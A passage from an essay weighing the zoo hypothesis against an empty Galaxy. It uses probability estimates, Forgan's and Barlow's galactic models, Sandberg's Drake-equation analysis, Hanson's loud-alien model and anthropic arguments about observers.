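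That argument works only if flaws would otherwise be equally common inside and outside the shadow, which depends on where and when the telescope pointed and where the flaws lie on each plate. The shortage had a significance of 22 standard deviations when compared with an evenly covered half of the sky, but only 7.6 after allowing for the telescope's actual coverage. When Villarroel and colleagues used only points near the centre of each plate, to avoid flaws at the edges, the significance fell to 2.6. They attribute this last drop to the smaller sample, because the shortage itself remained at about 30 per cent. They also accept that up to two thirds of their points may be false, including flaws. An independent team would need to find the same shortage in other plates before it could count as strong evidence.

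The claim falls well short of the standard for treating an anomaly as alien technology, since researchers still disagree about whether ordinary flaws fully explain the points. Proof that shiny artificial objects orbited Earth before 1957 would refute Ball's original zoo hypothesis but not the interdict hypothesis. The same is true of an alien probe in the asteroid belt.

Yang and Villarroel propose a clearer test, in which two telescopes between 100 and 1,000 kilometres apart photograph the same field at the same moment. A flaw or a local fault would affect only one image. A real object near Earth would appear in both, in slightly different positions, and the difference would give its distance. This test can't be done with the old plates, because no second observatory took a sufficiently deep image at the same moment.

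Human satellites and debris now produce so many flashes that new ones near Earth would be hard to interpret. Lacki suggests looking further away. A mirror orbiting the Sun would shine at us for hours, whereas satellites near Earth flash for seconds. The Rubin Observatory in Chile could see a mirror of only 100 square centimetres at the distance of the Sun, if it wasn't spinning. But the mirror would have to be at the right angle, which has a chance of about five in a million in any single snapshot of the whole sky. A civilisation that wanted to stay hidden could avoid even this small risk by giving its probes a dull surface.

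## How probable concealment is before any search

No search can change the odds between an empty Galaxy and a perfectly hidden population, so anyone who thinks one more likely than the other needs reasons that don't come from the silence. Let e be the prior probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, and let h be the probability that all other civilisations would stay hidden from us if any existed. The odds of concealment against an empty Galaxy are then

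$$\frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{empty})} = \frac{(1-e)\,h}{e}$$

If e starts at 0.3 and universal hiding has a 10 per cent chance, these odds are about 0.23, a little worse than 1 to 4. Most of the debate about hidden civilisations has concerned h, which depends on motives, treaties and politics, but e matters just as much and depends mainly on biology.

### One exception is enough

Everyone must want to stay hidden for concealment to be total, because a single message or spacecraft from a dissenter would end it. That makes it very hard for concealment to pass Hart's test, which requires an explanation to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history.

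In the first paper of the *Ĝ* infrared series, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) named the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of applying an explanation that fits one culture to every culture in the Galaxy's history. Their examples of such explanations include nuclear war, a life spent inside computer simulations, and a rule against admitting "immature" species to an interstellar club. The explanation would have few cases to cover if only a few spacefaring species had ever arisen, but Wright and colleagues reply that arguing this amounts to agreeing with Hart that intelligent life is rare.

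If each of n civilisations independently stays hidden with probability q, they all do with probability

$$h = q^n$$

With q at 0.99 and 500 civilisations, h is about 0.7 per cent. Hart's point that cultures change lowers h further, because n should then count decisions rather than civilisations. If each of the 500 reconsiders its policy 1,000 times, there are 500,000 decisions, and the chance of changing policy at each one must be no more than about 1 in 720,000 for h to reach one half.

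Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) quotes a version of this argument from Crawford and Schulze-Makuch that doesn't need a value for q. They assume only that civilisations vary in traits such as how likely they are to destroy themselves or to colonise. The more civilisations there have been, the more of them will have been unusually durable or expansive, and we ought to notice those. If there have been very few, we wouldn't expect any to be unusually durable or expansive.

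Ćirković turns the same thought into a rule, taken from Brin, that we should prefer answers to the Fermi paradox that rely on few independent causes. If all civilisations destroy themselves in nuclear wars, a great many separate wars have to end the same way, whereas a single gamma-ray burst could sterilise a large part of the Galaxy. In this literature, answers that need few causes are "hard" and those that need many are "soft".

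The rule is sensible, but it is only a rough guide to probability. Ten independent causes that each have a 99 per cent chance of operating will all do so about 90 per cent of the time, which is better than a single cause with a 50 per cent chance. A defender of concealment also doesn't have to accept that the decisions are independent. Suppose there is a probability s that something makes every civilisation hide, and that otherwise they decide separately. Then

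$$h = s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

With s at 5 per cent and the same 500 civilisations, h is 5.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the common cause. Sandberg and colleagues similarly distinguish separate failures to detect civilisations, which many observations soon outweigh, from systematic failures, which more observations of the same kind don't remove. The case for concealment therefore depends on finding a believable common cause.

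### Fear and good manners

Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests two causes of concealment that could apply across species. Evolutionary selection might operate on a cosmic scale, so that species which advertise their existence tend to be wiped out. Or intelligent species might simply realise that advertising could be dangerous and tend to stay quiet, whether or not the danger is real.

Selection is a stronger explanation than discretion alone, because it doesn't need every species to reach the same decision. But someone has to kill off the careless species so that only quiet ones survive, and a careless species may be visible for a long time before that happens. Without the killing, each species must still decide separately to hide. They might all have the same reason to be cautious, but some would probably be bolder than others, as some humans are. Both explanations also support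 the dark forest hypothesis rather than the zoo hypothesis.

A gentler proposal is that all old civilisations are considerate, because inconsiderate ones destroy themselves before they get old. Even if this is true, they might not hide. The science fiction writer James Cambias, quoted on the site Centauri Dreams, thinks visitors who introduced themselves and offered to leave would be behaving far better than visitors who watched us in secret, as a scientist watches bacteria. Some of the site's readers disagreed, arguing that we couldn't understand what we were consenting to. Since even a few well-meaning humans disagree about this, it seems unlikely that every ethical species in the Galaxy would agree.

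### Could the first civilisation set the rules?

A government would be a more direct common cause. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, examined whether the first civilisation in the Galaxy could have influenced all the later ones. His model draws each civilisation's date of origin from a bell curve and measures the gaps between these dates, especially between the first and the second. The earliest civilisation on a bell curve often arises well before the rest. In Hair's runs, it sometimes had the Galaxy to itself for as long as 300 million years, which would give it ample time to prepare for the others.

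Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had left out distance. Influence can't travel faster than light, so a civilisation that arises far away may develop its own customs before it hears from anyone. Forgan reran Hair's model 10,000 times for each of five settings, with between 100 and 10,000 civilisations, and placed the civilisations at random in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre. For each civilisation and the next to arise, he calculated

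$$H = c^2 (\Delta t)^2 - d^2$$

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between their arrivals and d is the distance between them. A civilisation arrives, in this model, when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. If H is positive, the older civilisation's signals reach the younger one's planet before the younger one can receive them, so it grows up with the existing rules. If H is negative, the "chain of culture" breaks.

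Forgan found that the chain broke repeatedly with all five settings. He then ran more realistic simulations that included the history of star formation and the supply of heavy elements, 30 with strict conditions for complex life and 30 with looser ones. The chain broke in these too, even when civilisations were scarce. He concluded that no single culture is likely to have dominated the whole Galaxy, and that several partial empires are more likely.

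However, the published numbers seem to contain a mistake. Forgan equates an H of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs with a head start of around 50 million years. The square root of H is about 45 kiloparsecs, or 146,000 light-years, so the head start should be 146,000 years. The calculation appears to use a value for the speed of light that is too low by a factor of about 300, which would make the chain look far more fragile than it is.

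The correct speed makes a large difference to Hair's model when civilisations are scarce. Light crosses Forgan's ring in less than 60,000 years, but 100 civilisations arising over billions of years would usually be tens of millions of years apart. By a rough calculation from Forgan's formula, the chain would be unbroken about 94 per cent of the time. With 10,000 civilisations, around 600 links would break, so Forgan's conclusion still holds for a crowded Galaxy.

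But in a sparse Galaxy, the long gaps between civilisations, which give light enough time to arrive, also give the senders time to die out. If civilisations arise 50 million years apart, each must survive for 50 million years to pass the rules on to the next.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan added lifetimes to the model. He listed the civilisations in order of arrival and made the first one the leader of a group. A later civilisation joined the group if the leader's signals had reached it before it emerged and the leader still existed. Any civilisation that couldn't join started its own group. One group would be a Galactic Club, and several would be "cliques".

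The results depended mostly on how long civilisations lasted and how close together in time they arose. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every one was isolated unless there were more than 300. When the standard deviation was reduced to a million years, the number of groups fell to about three, provided there were more than 1,000 civilisations. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single club formed only if the average lifetime was at least 250,000 years. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter, requiring all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to arise close together.

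This is nearly the opposite of Hair's scenario, where a long wait after the first arrival makes it easier for one culture to dominate. It is also hard to see why civilisations across the Galaxy would arise almost together after billions of years of separate evolution, unless something synchronised them. Gamma-ray bursts are one candidate, but Forgan notes that each could sterilise planets only within several thousand light-years, and that scientists dispute even this.

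A single authority might still be possible if one civilisation survived for an extremely long time. In his earlier paper, Forgan accepted that such a civilisation could repair the chain wherever it broke, but in 2016 he concluded that even an ancient, long-lived civilisation would fail to unite the Galaxy. His earlier view seems more plausible, because light can cross the wider ring he used in 2016 in about 65,000 years. If the first civilisation broadcast for billions of years, its signals would reach almost all the others before they built radio telescopes.

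A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested how the rules could last longer than the civilisations that made them. Each new civilisation would begin inside the zoo, learn the policy when the others released it from the zoo, and then apply the policy to the next civilisation. Another reader doubted that species with different biology and culture would simply accept the inherited policy.

Their exchange points to the main limitation of the models, which test whether a civilisation could have heard the rules but not whether it would obey them. Forgan acknowledges that his groups might change their customs as new members joined, or meet other groups and negotiate. He thinks that if a uniform policy exists, somebody probably imposed it, perhaps by force and against the wishes of many who must follow it. His models don't estimate how likely that is, but they do show that a common authority needs some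 civilisation or institution to last for at least millions of years.

### One local keeper

A single civilisation might be enough to maintain a zoo. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes how it could watch over a large region by sending robotic probes to nearby stars, where they would build factories from local material and launch more probes. Barlow assumes that the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, go up to 100 light-years at a time and need 1,000 years to build the next generation. Each step then takes 11,000 years, and the exploration front crosses the Galaxy in about ten million years.

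What happens next depends on how often such civilisations arise and how long they last. Let T be the average number of years between one civilisation and the next, and L the number of years that each one, or its probes, stays active. If both are more than ten million years and L is at least as large as T, the first civilisation can explore the whole Galaxy before it has a rival. It would know about any newcomer and could control its growth. If civilisations arise more often than that, their zones of exploration cover most of the Galaxy when

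$$L^3 \geq 10^{14} \times T$$

If a civilisation arises every 10,000 years, for example, civilisations need to last about a million years. Barlow argues that neighbours might then agree on borders, so Earth would lie in just one civilisation's zone. Only that civilisation would have to want us left alone, and n in the earlier calculation would fall from hundreds to one.

His own plan for human probes makes the motive easier to believe. A probe that found complex life would report home and wait for instructions, and in one version of the plan it would do nothing else. If human planners would start with a rule like that, other civilisations might too.

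The argument works well for visits but less well for signals. In the example, about 100 civilisations exist at any time. One controls the space around Earth, but radio waves from the other 99 can cross its borders, so they would all have to hide too. Alternatively, the local civilisation could block their signals, which would mean tampering with what we observe. Or the other 99 may not be hiding, and we may just not have found them yet. This seems to be the most believable form of the zoo hypothesis, because it needs only one secretive civilisation and our searches could easily have missed the rest. But the concealment isn't total, since a better telescope might find one of the others.

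Some of the difficulty that Barlow removes also returns over Earth's history. If each keeper lasts a million years, about 4,500 in succession must have left Earth alone since it formed. Centauri Dreams mentions Brin's related point that stars circle the Galaxy at different rates, so our nearest neighbours keep changing. If each keeper lasted a billion years, only about five would be needed. Then h could be quite high, but civilisations would have to be rare enough for one to control the Galaxy, but not so rare that none exist.

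Amri Wandel's suggestion that the hiding began only a few hundred or a few thousand years ago doesn't solve this. Zuckerman (2019), in *Why SETI Will Fail*, notes that Earth's atmosphere has been rich in oxygen for about two billion years. In that time, millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light-years, close enough for any civilisation there to have discovered life on Earth with space telescopes. Zuckerman thinks curiosity would have brought somebody here long before humans existed. He argues that visitors would have had no reason to hide from animals and plants, so by now they would be living openly throughout the Solar System.

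He assumes that visitors would settle here, as the Polynesians did in Hawaii, rather than take measurements and leave a probe behind. A rule protecting every living planet, as in Fogg's interdict hypothesis, would also explain why they hadn't spread. But such a rule must have been in force for billions of years, most of Earth's history, even if visitors may have needed to hide only since the invention of the telescope.

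### Whether we would see the keepers

In a 2024 blog post, *The Zoo Hypothesis: Objections*, Cambias argues that the keepers of a zoo can't hide themselves. He imagines keepers who protect a region of space around us by posting guards on all sides of it. Suppose they live at a distance R₁ from Earth and the zoo has a smaller radius, R₂. Their ships must travel R₁ + R₂ to reach the far side, and they can't outrun light. By the time all the guards are in place, light that left the keepers' home after the first ships set out has already reached Earth.

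If the home planet were 100 light-years away and the zoo had a radius of 30 light-years, the far guards would need at least 130 years to reach their posts. Light from the launch would reach us after 100 years, so we should be able to see the home system before the zoo was complete. Cambias thinks a civilisation capable of large interstellar projects would be impossible to hide because of its heat, radio emissions and lasers.

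He adds that the keepers would need to warn other travellers away, since shooting at them without notice might start a war. They could perhaps point their warning beacons away from us, but we should still see the beacons around other zoos.

The geometry correctly shows that the light has arrived, but we might not notice it. Croft's radio search would have missed a typical Type I civilisation. Infrared searches would be more likely to detect keepers who used most of their star's light, but the argument doesn't require them to use that much. Cambias also assumes that the zoo has an outer fence. Barlow's probes would already be in every system, so they could deal with intruders as they arrived, and agreed borders might make beacons unnecessary.

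The objection is much stronger against keepers with a lot of industry, because they would produce more waste heat and debris. A civilisation powerful enough to control the Galaxy could impose the rules more easily but would have more trouble staying hidden, so a defender of the zoo hypothesis can't simply assume that the keepers are powerful enough to enforce them.

### Whether anybody is there to hide

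Sandberg and colleagues argue that an empty Galaxy would not be very surprising. If they are right, there is less reason to try to make concealment plausible. People usually put a single best guess for each term into the Drake equation and multiply them, which treats every guess as certain. Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show the effect this can have.

Suppose the probability that a civilisation arises at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. With that single figure, we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the average number of civilisations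 is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. A few draws with very large numbers of civilisations keep the average up, while in many others one or two small factors are enough to bring the product close to zero.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the Drake equation. When they drew values at random from published estimates of each term, the chance of fewer than one civilisation in the Galaxy was 30 per cent. They also set their own ranges, based on how much scientists know. With these ranges, the average was 27 million civilisations but the median was 0.32, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 52 per cent.

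Most of that figure comes from the origin of life, because nobody knows how often chemistry produces it. Estimates of the rate depend on quantities such as the volume of suitable material and the size of the first working molecules. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They set its median at one origin per habitable planet, which favours extraterrestrial life, and report that a median ten billion times higher would have little effect.

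If e is 0.52, the odds of concealment against an empty Galaxy are 0.92 × h, so concealment is less probable even if every civilisation that existed would certainly hide. If e is 0.30, as in the published estimates, concealment is more probable only if h is above 0.43. None of the common causes discussed so far seems likely enough to justify a figure that high.

Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how various observations should change the 52 per cent. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises it to 53 per cent, and finding no Type III civilisations in a large survey of galaxies raises it to 66 per cent. The largest increase, to 99.6 per cent, comes from observing that nobody seems to have settled our part of the Galaxy. That calculation assumes that civilisations would settle it permanently and that we would know if they had, which believers in the zoo hypothesis deny. If we allow a 10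 per cent chance that all civilisations hide, the 99.6 per cent falls to about 91 per cent, and most of the remaining probability is that hidden civilisations exist.

The weak point is the width of the range for the origin of life, which reflects a judgement about how little is known. A biologist who thought the process was well enough understood could choose a much narrower range. If life and the later steps that Sandberg and colleagues group with it happened on every suitable planet, their other ranges would give roughly a 10 per cent chance of an empty Galaxy. Concealment would then be more probable than emptiness for any h above about 0.11. It would also be more probable that civilisations exist that aren't hiding but that we haven't found.

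A discovery about biology could therefore change the relative odds of two hypotheses that no search for technology can tell apart. Centauri Dreams suggests that planetary probes might settle the question within decades if they found life on a world such as Titan, though life on Mars might only show that microbes can travel between neighbouring planets. Finding microbes alone wouldn't bring e down to 10 per cent, because the later steps might still be very rare. Sandberg and colleagues also count only civilisations that exist now, so some of the galaxies they treat as empty would have had inhabitants in the past.

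### Loud civilisations and quiet ones

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate the number of quiet civilisations indirectly. They define "loud" civilisations as those that expand, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others from arising there. "Quiet" civilisations, which would include any hidden ones, are much harder to see.

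Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humans seem to be early. Suppose that life must pass through n "hard steps" to reach our level, each so improbable that it normally takes far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of having completed them all rises as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no habitable planet lasts more than 50 billion years.

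They explain our early arrival by a deadline. Loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and nobody like us can arise after that. Their model has three parameters:

- how steeply the rate at which loud civilisations appear rises with time, which they take from the number of hard steps in Earth's history
- how common loud civilisations are, which they get by assuming that our date of arrival is typical of theirs
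- how fast they expand, which must be very fast, since otherwise we would see the regions they control.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. It also estimates that each will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies, which implies that they begin very far apart.

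If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, the number of loud ones limits the number of quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues find that to expect even one other quiet civilisation in our Galaxy's whole history, the chance of a quiet civilisation turning loud must be below about 1 in 10,000. By the same proportion, expecting 500 would require a chance below about 1 in 5 million. This again requires uniformity of motive, but the number comes from a model of the universe rather than from guesses about alien politics.

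The result depends on several assumptions that a defender of concealment could reject. If planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for advanced life and the hard steps are few, humans may not be early, and no deadline is needed to explain when we appeared. Loud civilisations may not exist, in which case they can't be used to estimate the number of quiet ones. A strict authority could also keep the chance of a quiet civilisation turning loud extremely low, but it would have to succeed in a great many galaxies, because in the model loud civilisations can arrive from far outside our own.

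### Counting observers

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers. One version, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers. Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and a 10 per cent chance that it has 1,000 civilisations, all hidden except ours. If we multiply each probability by the number of civilisations, the weights are 0.9 and 100, so the populous Galaxy gets a probability of about 99 per cent. Silence can't lower that probability if the other civilisations are perfectly hidden, so this seems to be a powerful argument for concealment.

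Supporters of the assumption argue that we were more likely to exist if there were more places for us to exist. Nick Bostrom's best-known objection is a story about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to do an experiment to choose between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already almost certain. Many people find his conclusion absurd, although some supporters of the assumption accept it.

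The argument is also incomplete when applied to the zoo hypothesis, because it accounts for our existence but ignores the fact that we are not keepers. If 999 of the 1,000 civilisations are keepers, a civilisation picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in our position. This exactly cancels the extra factor of 1,000, and the probability of the populous Galaxy returns to 10 per cent. Counting observers favours a hidden population only if many civilisations are, or once were, kept in ignorance as we are. If every civilisation begins inside the zoo, the full factor of 1,000 may apply.

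A rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, gives no extra weight to a hypothesis for having more observers. Instead, the weight depends on how typical we would be of all the observers there are. If nearly all of them are keepers, we are very untypical, so the same 1 in 1,000 counts against the zoo, and no extra weight cancels it. The probability of the populous Galaxy falls to about 0.01 per cent. Three defensible ways of treating our own existence therefore give probabilities of 99, 10 and 0.01 per cent, and philosophers haven't agreed on which to use.

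Barlow cautions that the existence of at least one civilisation in our Galaxy doesn't show that civilisations are common. Even if they arose in only one galaxy in a billion, the inhabitants of such a galaxy would still find that it contained a civilisation.

Observer selection can also make an empty Galaxy less surprising. Wright and colleagues describe the possibility that we could only have evolved in a galaxy that nobody had already taken over. Civilisations might then be common in the universe, and ours would still be the only one in its galaxy. Unlike most anthropic arguments, this is one astronomers can check, because many other galaxies should contain civilisations. The infrared surveys have so far found none that use a large share of their galaxy's starlight.
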